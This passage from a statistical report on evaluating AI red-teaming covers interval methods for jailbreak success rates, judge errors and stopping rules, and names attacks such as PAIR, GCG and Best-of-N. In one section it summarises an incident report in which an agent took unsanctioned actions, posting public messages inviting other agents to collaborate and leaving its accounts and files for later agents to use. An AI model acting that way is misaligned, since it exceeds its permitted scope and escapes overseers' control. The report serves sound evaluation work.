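where t is the 97.5% quantile of a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of groups minus one. With 20 groups this lowers the sample size by another 12%, and with five groups it halves it. In Anglin's simulation with 20 people, the first adjustment raised coverage to 93.0% and the second to 94.7%. The same adjustments did not rescue the Wald interval.

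She also calculated how to divide 400 texts among people at a correlation of 0.1. The interval's half-width was 4.3 percentage points with 10 texts per person and 9.3 with 50. For a safety campaign with a fixed number of attempts, this favors using more prompts with fewer attempts on each.

### A sample size of 5,000

Published work often ignores the groups. For example, *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) calculates Wilson intervals with n = 5,000, from 1,000 prompts and five random seeds (which control the random choices in the attack). This treats the 5,000 runs as independent, which contradicts an appendix to the paper that gives each request its own success probability.

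If the correlation between seeds were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 5,000 runs would be equivalent to about 1,670 independent runs. For an attack success rate of 80%, the Wilson interval would widen from 79%–81% to 78%–82% (own arithmetic). The wider interval hardly matters for the paper's comparisons, which involve differences of 12 points or more.

A bigger problem is that the study may not have used 1,000 prompts. The methods section describes the data as a subset of JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, but doesn't give the subset's size. For one attack and judge, rates differed by up to 50 percentage points between seeds. The results section partly attributes this to a "small 10-prompt evaluation set", in which one changed outcome moves the rate by 10 points. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone would typically spread the rates from the five seeds over less than 4 points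 (own arithmetic).

Ten prompts with five seeds each would give 50 runs. For an 80% success rate, the Wilson interval would be 67% to 89% if the runs were independent, and 56% to 93% if runs of the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5 (own arithmetic). The paper does not say clearly which experiments used ten prompts, so readers can't tell how many of its intervals have the wrong width. A table with the number of prompts, seeds and successes for each experiment would let them work this out.

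### Actions, runs and models

AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs, and the rate depends on what counts as a trial. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Claude Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs of Mythos 5, one of the 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. The table gives Wilson intervals for the counts that are proportions (own arithmetic).

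| What is counted | Count | Rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, all models | 19 in 122 runs | 16 per 100 runs | not a proportion |
| Affected runs, all models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Affected runs, Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| Affected runs, GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Affected runs, other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

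Counting actions instead of runs nearly doubles the apparent rate. Pooling the models hides the difference between Mythos 5 and the rest, and the 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model.

Even the interval for Mythos 5 is probably too narrow, because its runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI writes that the 19 cases "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one sustained line of activity. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope.

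The nine affected runs may therefore represent only a few independent events. No correction that treats runs as independent can fix this, because one run can affect another. AISI could estimate the rate better by repeating the test with agents that cannot leave anything for each other. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### Four remedies

An evaluator can reduce each group to one outcome, for example whether any attempt on a prompt succeeded. If the prompts are independent, an exact interval for the share of vulnerable prompts then keeps its guaranteed coverage, however correlated the attempts on each prompt are. Its upper limit is also valid for the average success rate per attempt, because a prompt is at least as likely to yield at least one success in several attempts as in a single attempt. But the limit can be far too high for that rate when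 attempts on a vulnerable prompt succeed only occasionally.

The cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses it to measure how many deliberately planted errors an AI reviewer finds in scientific papers, since a reviewer that finds one error in a paper is more likely to find the others. The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw papers at random with replacement, until the sample has as many papers as the original.
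2. Divide the number of errors found in these papers by the number planted in them.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and report the middle 95% of the results.

The cluster bootstrap needs no model of the correlation, but it needs enough groups. In Anglin's simulations with about 30 texts per person, its coverage never reached 95%, and it stayed below 90% with fewer than 20 people. A hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples the texts within each person, did better. Its coverage with 20 people was 94.7% after adding an imaginary person who had one success and one failure.

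A beta-binomial likelihood jointly estimates the average failure rate and the correlation between trials. A hierarchical Bayesian model can also include several levels, such as attempts within prompts within templates.

Applied to the computer-use test, these methods give very different intervals (own arithmetic). The table also includes Anglin's adjusted Wilson interval.

| Method | Interval for 11 successes in 2,800 attempts |
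|---|---|
| Wilson, all attempts independent | 0.22% to 0.70% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0% to 1.2% |
| Wilson, both adjustments | 0.06% to 2.5% |
| Beta-binomial likelihood | 0.01% to 12% |
| Exact, one outcome per scenario | 0.2% to 34% of scenarios |

The bootstrap's lower limit is zero because 35% of its samples leave out the one vulnerable scenario. Its upper limit assumes that no scenario is more vulnerable than that one. The beta-binomial model allows for worse scenarios that the test missed. This is a realistic concern. If one scenario in ten were highly vulnerable, a random sample of 14 would include none of them 23% of the time.

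A hierarchical model could narrow the beta-binomial range by assuming in advance that very vulnerable scenarios are improbable, but the 14 scenarios could not confirm that assumption. With only one affected scenario, any upper limit near 1% rests mostly on the method's assumptions. To support a claim about new scenarios, the evaluator needs to test more scenarios. Both models become much more useful with dozens of scenarios, several of them affected, because the evaluator can then estimate from the data how much scenarios differ.

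When groups have unequal numbers of attempts, evaluators must also decide which rate to estimate. In *Cortex*, a study of controls on coding agents, Dinu and Zeba (2026) distinguish the rate among all attempts from the average of the rates for each case. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts on one promising prompt and succeeds 50 times, then tries 99 other prompts once each without success. The rate among all attempts is about 25%, but the average of the rates for each prompt is 0.5%. Readers can infer little about one of these rates from an interval for the other.

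### After zero events

When no attempt succeeds, the data contain no information about the correlation, ρ. A success rate of zero would make this result certain at any ρ, so every value of ρ can fit the data equally well.

Suppose campaign A consisted of 20 prompts with ten attempts each. The next table gives the two-sided 95% upper limit on its success rate for several assumed correlations. One column puts the effective sample size into the exact formula, and the other uses the beta-binomial probability of seeing no successes. The figures are this report's own calculations.

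| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.05 | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.185 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 9.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 | 16.8% | 16.8% |

The columns differ because the design effect describes the variance of the rate, while the upper limit depends on the probability of a zero count. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore calls the effective sample size a first-order heuristic and prefers the beta-binomial model. But the assumed correlation affects the upper limit far more than the choice between these two methods.

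Reducing each prompt to one outcome gives 0 of 20 and an upper limit of 16.8%, the same as assuming complete correlation. This limit needs no assumption about how attempts on a prompt are related. Fitting a beta-binomial likelihood and choosing, for each possible success rate, the correlation that best explains the zero count also leads to complete correlation. The joint likelihood becomes (1 − p)²⁰, as if the campaign had made 20 attempts.

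The cluster bootstrap gives a zero-width interval because every resampled group contains only failures. Dinu and Zeba warn that such an interval is "not evidence of zero population uncertainty". Anglin's imaginary person does not solve the problem here. Adding an imaginary prompt with one success and one failure to campaign A gives a cluster-bootstrap upper limit of about 1.6%, below the exact limit for 200 independent attempts (own arithmetic). Her simulations had a success rate of 90%, so they did not test the method on failures this rare.

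A hierarchical model always gives an interval, but after a zero count its width depends on the prior for the correlation. With a uniform prior on the success rate, campaign A's upper limit is 1.8% if the analyst assumes that attempts are independent and 16% if the analyst assumes that they are completely correlated. The analyst can estimate the correlation from an earlier model that failed more often. This is reasonable if the new safeguard lowers the success rate of all prompts, which also tends to lower the correlation, but risky if the safeguard blocks most attacks completely and leaves a few as effective as before.

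For the browser test of Opus 5, the earlier one-sided limit of 0.23% of attempts corresponds to no correlation within scenarios, and the limit of 2.3% of scenarios corresponds to complete correlation. At a correlation of 0.185, the beta-binomial limit is 0.42% of attempts (own arithmetic). A developer could publish 2.3% as the limit that holds for any correlation within scenarios, and the lower figures with their assumptions.

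Evaluators can avoid much of this uncertainty when they plan the campaign. If campaign A had tried 200 independently chosen prompts once each, its upper limit would be 1.8% without any assumption about repeated attempts. The prompts would also have to come from many different templates, because 200 prompts from five templates could still amount to little more than five independent trials.

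## Repeated attempts, adaptive attackers and stopping rules

Testing 200 prompts once each is a good way to estimate the average success rate per attempt. But an attacker can try again after a refusal, so a developer also needs to know how many harmful requests would succeed within K attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens comparing these two kinds of attack success rate to comparing three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

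### The K-attempt formula

If every attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 1% and K = 90, this is 1 − 0.405, or about 60%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) use these numbers in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* to show how far a reported rate can rise when only the number of attempts changes.

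The formula's result always increases with p, so applying it to both ends of an interval for p gives an interval for the result. The exact intervals per attempt are 0% to 1.83% for campaign A and 0.12% to 3.57% for campaign B. For 90 attempts, they become 0% to 81% and 10% to 96% (own arithmetic). Campaign A's 200 attempts without a success therefore can't rule out an attack that works four times out of five when the attacker has 90 tries.

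Nguyen and colleagues also tried repeating requests to Llama 2, an older open model. Without a jailbreak, none of their 50 harmful requests succeeded in the main benchmark. They then collected 100 answers to each unchanged request, and a language-model judge counted half of the requests as successful. If all requests were equally difficult, a success rate of 0.7% per attempt would produce this result, and a single pass through the 50 requests would yield no successes 71% of the time (own arithmetic). However, some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, and a judge's false successes also accumulate over repeated attempts.

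### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to a single request. For a set of requests, the analyst has to average (1 − p)ᴷ over their different success rates, which is not the same as inserting the average rate. If the rates follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the share of requests still unbroken after K attempts is

Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × Γ(β + K)/Γ(α + β + K)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, the distribution from the discussion of correlated trials, with a mean rate of 9.1% (own arithmetic).

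| Attempts per request | Broken if every request has the mean rate | Broken under the beta distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

Using the mean rate p in 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ overstates the risk because vulnerable requests are broken early and later attempts are mostly on resistant ones. The share of requests broken within K attempts can be anywhere from p to the formula's value. Suppose campaign B tried 200 requests once each and had two successes. That result would fit both a model that always answers 1% of requests and never answers the rest, and a model that answers every request 1% of the time. After 90 attempts per request, the first model has failed on 1% of requests and the second on 60%. Trying each request once is the best design for measuring the average rate, but it provides almost no information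 about persistent attackers, so the evaluator has to repeat at least some requests.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment with 100 harmful prompts. Changing the model's temperature hardly affected the average success rate for single attempts, except at the highest settings, but it greatly changed the distribution of success probabilities across prompts.

When an evaluator has recorded n attempts on a request, k of them successful, there is an unbiased estimate for any K up to n:

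1 − C(n − k, K)/C(n, K)

This estimate is the share of all possible selections of K recorded attempts that contain at least one success. For two successes in 200 attempts and K = 90, it is 70%, whereas putting the observed 1% success rate into the K-attempt formula gives 60% (own arithmetic). Dinu and Zeba note that the estimate is undefined when K exceeds n, the number of recorded attempts, so it can't predict the effect of more attempts than the evaluator made.

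### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

Going beyond the recorded attempts requires a model of how requests differ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER, which fits a beta-binomial model to the number of successes on each request. For large K, the share of broken requests is then approximately

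S(K) ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × K^(−α)

The unbroken share shrinks as a power of K. With α = 0.4, ten times as many attempts divide it by about 2.5. A smaller α means that more requests have success rates close to zero, so additional attempts achieve less. The version of SABER that usually performed best takes only α from the fit and starts from the observed share after n attempts:

S(K) ≈ 1 − [1 − S(n)] × (n/K)^α

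Feng and colleagues tested it on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They used twelve set-ups, covering every combination of three automated attackers, two target models and two judges. In each set-up, they made 10,000 attempts on every request to establish the true share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts. They then predicted that share from random samples of 100 attempts per request.

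SABER's predictions were wrong by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline, which inserts each request's observed success rate into the K-attempt formula. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25 points, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66.) The baseline does badly because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B of an attack that randomly scrambles the text of a request, the baseline predicted with one of the judges that 65% of requests would succeed. The true share was 88%, and SABER predicted 89%.

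The same experiments show that the most effective attack can depend on K. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random scrambling did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write jailbreak suffixes, but scrambling was ahead by the 15th attempt. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

None of the twelve set-ups involved rare failures. In every set-up, 1,000 attempts were enough to break at least 72% of requests, and the lowest average success rate in the fitted models was 3% per attempt (own arithmetic). The beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine set-ups. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this tendency to underestimate, which is the more dangerous error for a safety forecast.

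SABER's confidence intervals ignore the uncertainty in S(n). The method calculates a Wald interval for α and inserts its limits into the last formula. With 159 requests, 100 attempts each, and again α = 0.4 and β = 4, the uncertainty in α alone makes the interval for 1,000 attempts about five percentage points wide. If the result is meant to apply to new requests of the same kind, the uncertainty in S(100) alone would produce an interval of about the same width (own arithmetic). Feng and colleagues do not report how often their intervals contain the true value.

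With these values of α and β and a budget of 10,000 attempts, making about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests gives the most precise estimate of α.

### Requests with no observed success

In the beta example, 42 of the 159 requests (26%) are unbroken after 100 attempts. The fitted model predicts that 60% of these will be broken within the next 900 attempts, leaving 17. But the 42 requests provide little evidence for this, because 100 failed attempts are almost as likely at a very low success rate as at zero. The prediction comes from the other 117 requests and assumes that one smooth curve describes all 159.

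Some requests may be unbreakable, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests has a success rate of exactly zero, so S(K) levels off at 1 − π. If all 42 remaining requests were unbreakable, the share broken within 1,000 attempts would stay at 74% instead of rising to 89%. A cautious evaluator would publish the observed 74% and give the 89% as a forecast that depends on the beta assumption.

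If no request succeeds, α approaches zero in the best fit, and the predicted share of requests broken is 0% for any number of attempts. SABER therefore can't turn campaign A's result into a useful forecast. An evaluator can still treat each request as one trial and calculate an exact upper limit on the share broken within the number of attempts made, but a limit for 1,000 attempts requires making 1,000 attempts on each request.

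### Rare behaviour at deployment scale

A widely used model also receives many more distinct queries than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a test of a few hundred queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query among many thousands would be. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour.

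They use only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, rather than fitting the whole distribution. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that under certain conditions −ln(−ln p) increases linearly with ln n, where p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%. Extending the line gives 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 2% for the worst of 100,000 (own arithmetic).

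This method can work when the test produces no failures, because it uses more than counts. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability of a particular harmful answer from the model's word-by-word probabilities, so they could measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling. Evaluators without access to these probabilities have to sample many answers to each query, and they can fit the line to ten points only if ten queries each produce at least one success.

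The forecasts are useful as order-of-magnitude estimates. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method based on a log-normal distribution was too low 72% of the time. The paper gives no uncertainty estimates for individual forecasts and leaves them to future work. It also extrapolates by at most three orders of magnitude, whereas a deployed model may receive billions of queries.

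SABER keeps the requests fixed and increases the number of attempts, so its forecast depends on how many requests have success rates close to zero. Jones and colleagues add new queries, so their forecast depends on the few queries with the highest success rates. Both methods assume that the test requests are representative of later ones and that attackers don't adapt.

### When the evaluator decides to stop

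Suppose an evaluator finds the first success on attempt 100. If the plan was to make 100 attempts, the exact upper limit is 5.4%. If the plan was to stop at the first success, the number of attempts is what varies between campaigns. The upper limit is then the rate at which the search would last 100 attempts or more with a probability of 2.5%. That happens when the first 99 attempts fail, so

(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.025

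and p = 3.7%. The lower limit is 0.025% under both plans. The likelihood is proportional to p(1 − p)⁹⁹ in both cases, so the 95% likelihood interval is 0.06% to 4.3% whatever the plan was (own arithmetic). Bayesian intervals don't change either, provided that the prior is the same.

According to the likelihood principle, this is correct, because the likelihood function contains all the evidence that the data provide about the rate. The evaluator's choice of plan didn't change any of the model's 100 responses. Many red teams also have no definite plan. If nobody knows whether the team would have continued after a success on attempt 40, the exact interval is undefined.

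Those who insist on coverage reply that the plan affects how often a method misleads people. Suppose a developer wants to claim a failure rate below 1% and recalculates the one-sided exact limit after every attempt. The limit first falls below 1% after 299 attempts without a success, 473 with one, 628 with two or 773 with three. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the developer has a 5% chance of passing at attempt 299, but an 11% chance of passing at one of these four points (own arithmetic). The chance keeps growing as testing continues. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) cites the general result that a tester who keeps checking a p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

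A Bayesian can answer that, even with this stopping rule, the posterior is still correct on average across models whose failure rates follow the prior. But that gives little reassurance to a regulator deciding about one model that may be just above the limit, especially if the developer chose both the prior and when to stop. The coverage argument is therefore stronger for a public safety claim, although the likelihood argument works well for combining results as long as the evaluators publish every attempt.

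*Knowing When to Stop* presents optstop, a Bayesian stopping tool from AISI. It uses 97% credible intervals by default, and in the main experiments it stopped once the interval was narrower than five percentage points. This cut the number of planned trials by between 57% and 97%, and scores differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points on average. A difference of that size is small enough for most benchmarks, but it is more than half of campaign B's failure rate.

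Stopping rules based on interval width are risky for rare failures because the interval is narrowest when no attempt has succeeded, so testing ends soonest in that case. The tool therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. With a uniform prior and a five-percentage-point threshold, a test with no successes would stop after about 420 attempts with this safeguard, compared with about 80 otherwise (own arithmetic). The main experiments did not trigger the safeguard because their lowest success rate was about 5%, but the paper tests it separately.

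### Intervals that allow continuous monitoring

Sequential methods let an evaluator check the results after every attempt and still keep the stated error rate. In one approach, an auditor starts with a stake of 1 and repeatedly bets against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 1% or more. Each unsuccessful attack multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each successful one multiplies it by 0.1. Each factor is the outcome's probability at a failure rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at 1%.

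On average, each attempt leaves the stake unchanged if the true rate is 1% and shrinks it if the rate is higher. By Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An auditor who reaches 20 can therefore reject the hypothesis, no matter how often they looked or why they stopped. Statisticians call a stake with this property an e-process. The likelihood ratio that Zhou, Vossler and colleagues describe as the simplest option goes back to Wald's sequential test of 1945.

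| Successes so far | Attempts needed, number fixed in advance | Attempts needed, checking continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 332 |
| 1 | 473 | 587 |
| 2 | 628 | 842 |

Continuous checking requires 33 extra attempts if there are no successes and 214 if there are two (my calculation). The auditor has to choose the alternative rate, here 0.1%, before testing. A poor choice slows the test but doesn't invalidate it.

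A confidence sequence gives an interval after every attempt, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true failure rate. *CELEUS (2026)* and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models (2026)* apply sequential methods of this kind to language models. CELEUS stops testing when the interval reaches a chosen precision.

For rare failures, the choice of formula matters a great deal. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence with the half-width

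r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. For campaign A, this gives an upper limit of 12.1%, and lowering it to 1% would take more than 32,000 attempts without a success (own arithmetic). The formula is so wide because it allows for the variance of a rate near 50%, whatever the data show.

A confidence sequence based on the binomial likelihood is much narrower. For each possible rate, the auditor divides the average likelihood over all rates from 0 to 1 by the likelihood at that rate, and excludes the rate if the ratio ever reaches 20. After 200 attempts, the remaining range is 0% to 4.1% for campaign A and 0.01% to 6.2% for campaign B (own arithmetic). These upper limits are about twice the exact ones. Both ranges are likelihood intervals that allow a larger drop in log-likelihood, 8.3 for campaign A and 7.0 for campaign B instead of 1.92. The likelihood approach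 can therefore guarantee coverage under any stopping rule if the auditor accepts wider intervals.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

An adaptive attacker reads each refusal and changes the next prompt. The success probability then depends on everything that happened before, and the K-attempt formula becomes

P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

where the last factor belongs to attempt K, and each p is the probability of success given that all earlier attempts failed. Suppose an attacker starts at 1% and gains one percentage point with every refusal. Ten attempts then succeed 43% of the time, compared with 10% for an attacker who stays at 1% (own arithmetic). An attacker who begins with the best idea and gradually runs out of alternatives would show the opposite pattern. The total number of successes and attempts doesn't reveal which pattern applies.

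Most attackers also stop once they succeed. This can distort the estimated success rate per attempt, though not the share of requests broken within K attempts. Suppose every attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the attacker keeps trying each request until it succeeds. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives about 1%, which is correct. Calculating a rate for each request and then averaging the rates gives 4.7%, because a success on the first attempt counts as a rate of 100% (own arithmetic).

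Dinu and Zeba therefore count a whole adaptive search as one trial with a fixed budget. An example is PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes a prompt, a second judges the target's answer, and the first revises the prompt. Nguyen and colleagues tested PAIR with three of these searches in parallel and up to three rounds in each, so a request could produce up to nine answers. The binomial model treats the three searches together as one trial and uses only their overall result.

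Counting searches instead of attempts makes the sample much smaller. If campaign A's 200 attempts were ten searches of 20 attempts each, the exact upper limit would be 31% of searches instead of 1.8% of attempts. The limit also applies only to that attacker and that budget. If the attacker reuses a trick from one request on the next, the searches are no longer independent, so the evaluator should erase the attacker's memory between them. Human experts can't forget what they have learned, so a single team's campaign may have to count as one trial. An exact interval for zero successes in one trial runs from 0% to 97.5% (own arithmetic).

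An adaptive search also favors difficult cases, so Zhou, Vossler and colleagues say it can't measure a model's average performance. They test two other hypotheses. The "model's null" is that the model performs acceptably on every group of inputs above a chosen size. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor's strategy will eventually find such a group on which the model doesn't perform acceptably. Their e-processes can test both while the auditor freely chooses the next case, and sometimes reach a conclusion after only 20 observations. Rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this audit. It supports a claim about the model's general robustness only if the auditor would eventually have found any weakness that exists.

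## Judge errors and rates that measure different things

Every interval so far assumes that the count of successes is correct. If a judge mislabels responses, or if two campaigns count different things, a larger sample only gives a narrower interval around the wrong number. Several recent papers argue that these errors are often much larger than the sampling error in published attack success rates.

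### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability defined by a threat model. The threat model specifies which responses count as harmful, which requests attackers make, and the conditions they work under, such as the number of attempts. Two rates can be compared if the underlying probabilities are comparable and each rate validly measures its own probability, but a confidence interval does not show whether either condition holds.

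Their main example is a published comparison in which one jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B and a rival called GCG on 31%. The first method sampled 392 responses to each request, using 49 settings for the model's randomness, and a scoring model picked the most promising response. GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, had one response per request. A request that succeeds on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

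Chouldechova and colleagues used their temperature experiment, run on the same 100 requests, to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of the extra tries. They sampled 49 responses to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single response mostly stayed near 20%, but the share of requests with at least one success rose steeply as the responses became more varied. Most of the first method's apparent advantage therefore came from many varied attempts. On another set of 160 requests, sampling 50 responses to each unaltered request succeeded on 83% of them. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, though with a different judge.

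The 160 requests also show the second condition failing. Ten of them are in the category "Political Activities", for which the earlier study reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten with OpenAI's usage policy and found that one would be a clear violation to answer, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

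### Three judges for the same attacks

Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests per model, and compared three judges. The first judge searches for refusal phrases and counts a response as a success if it finds none. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, that uses a written rubric to score how specific and convincing a response is. The table gives the number of successes out of 150 for three of the attacks.

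| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| Nested fictional scenes (DeepInception) | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| Persuasive rewording | 93 | 10 | 79 |

For the translation attack, the Wilson interval is 91.5% to 98.2% under keyword matching and 1.0% to 6.7% under the rubric. Changing the judge moves the rate by 93 percentage points, about 17 times the width of the rubric interval. The 150 cases are the same 50 requests put to three models, so they may be correlated. If they were equivalent to only 50 independent trials, the rubric's upper limit would still be below 12% (own arithmetic).

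Much of the gap comes from responses that contain no refusal phrase but don't help either. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English.

The classifier counts more successes than the rubric for translation and fewer for the other two attacks, so the judges differ in more than strictness. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, since the judges may define success differently. Nobody had checked the rubric judge against human labels in this setting. The only evidence is an informal review of their experiment with 100 answers to each unchanged request. The reviewer counted about 42% of requests as successful, compared with 50% under the rubric, 80% under the classifier and 100% under keyword matching.

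The number of attempts also affected the attacks' rankings. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request initially beat DeepInception by 64% to 32%, but it lost by 16% to 66% when each attack was limited to five candidate responses. The new setup also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

### Repeated verdicts on one response

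A language-model judge with a temperature above zero can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis and colleagues compared the usual rule, which counts an attack as successful after one harmful verdict, with a rule that requires ten harmful verdicts in a row. The stricter rule lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge.

With the judge's temperature at zero, the two rules gave identical rates. Raising the temperature to 1.0 reduced the rate under the ten-verdict rule by 15 to 54 points. The largest fall, from 86% to 32%, was for Crescendo, an attack that builds up over several turns of conversation. (The paper's introduction describes this as temperature inflating the rate from a single verdict, but the detailed results describe a fall under the stricter rule.)

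Monteuuis and colleagues interpret the lower rates as the removal of chance successes, but some of the removed responses may have been harmful. If a judge recognises a harmful response 95% of the time, the response passes all ten independent checks only about 60% of the time. Without human labels, an evaluator can't tell how many of the removed successes were real. Setting the temperature to zero makes verdicts repeatable, as they are with keyword matching, but doesn't make them correct.

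### Checking judges against people

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of human labels here, in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They ran five attacks on four open models, used one automated judge to flag harmful responses, and had people label 6,642 of the flagged ones. On these responses, other judges from the literature were on average only slightly better than a coin flip. The test was hard because the first judge had already filtered out the obvious refusals. The same judges would make far fewer mistakes per response over a whole campaign, where most responses may be refusals.

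By the paper's counts, people considered only 1,437 (22%) of the flagged responses harmful. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also reports that labels become rarer towards the harmful end of the scale, which fits these counts. Judge accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic, so a judge validated on one kind of response may fail on another.

Schwinn and colleagues correct a success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful. This removes false successes but can't restore real successes that the judge missed, because no human labelled the unflagged responses.

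### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let p be the true success rate, s the judge's sensitivity (the share of real successes it flags) and f its false-positive rate (the share of failed attacks it flags). In n attempts, np attacks succeed and the judge flags snp of them. The other n(1 − p) attacks fail, and the judge flags fn(1 − p) of those. Dividing the total by n gives the expected observed rate:

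r = sp + f(1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe models appear different. Both models have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. If the judge's errors are mostly false positives on one model and mostly misses on the other, the observed rates can be 60% and 46%. With 1,000 attempts on each model, the interval for the difference would be 14 ± 4 points (own arithmetic), and more attempts would only narrow the interval around this false difference.

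When failures are rare, false positives matter far more than misses, because almost every attempt is a chance for a false positive. Suppose the true rate is 0.5%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-positive rate is 1%. The observed rate is then

0.9 × 0.5% + 1% × 99.5% = 1.45%

and 69% of the counted successes are false. With 10,000 attempts, the Wilson interval would run from 1.2% to 1.7% and exclude the true rate. If the developer then halved the true rate, the observed rate would fall only to 1.22%, so most of the improvement would be invisible (own arithmetic).

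If the judge had the same false-positive rate in campaign B, false positives alone could explain that campaign's successes. Even if the model never failed, 60% of campaigns with 200 attempts would show two or more successes. Campaign A recorded no successes, so the only judge errors that could have affected its result are real successes the judge missed. If the judge recognises only 80% of real successes, the exact upper limit for campaign A rises from 1.83% to 2.3%.

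False successes also accumulate over repeated attempts, following the K-attempt formula. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly count 39.5% of requests as successful after 50 attempts on each. The Best-of-N attack in the study by Schwinn and colleagues makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. At 10,000 attempts, even a false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce a false success on 63% of requests (own arithmetic). Both calculations assume independent errors. Errors that cluster on a few confusing requests would accumulate more slowly.

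### Subtracting the false successes

Solving the formula for p gives a corrected estimate:

p̂ = (r̂ − f̂)/(ŝ − f̂)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is a standard way to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. The evaluator estimates s and f from a validation sample that both people and the judge have labelled.

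The formula has the same form as background subtraction in physics, where the experimenter subtracts the expected number of background events from the count and divides by the detector's efficiency. False positives correspond to background events, and the judge's sensitivity corresponds to the detector's efficiency. (This comparison is the report's own.) In both cases, the quantity being subtracted is uncertain, and the final error bar has to include that uncertainty.

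With m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful responses in the validation sample, the standard error is

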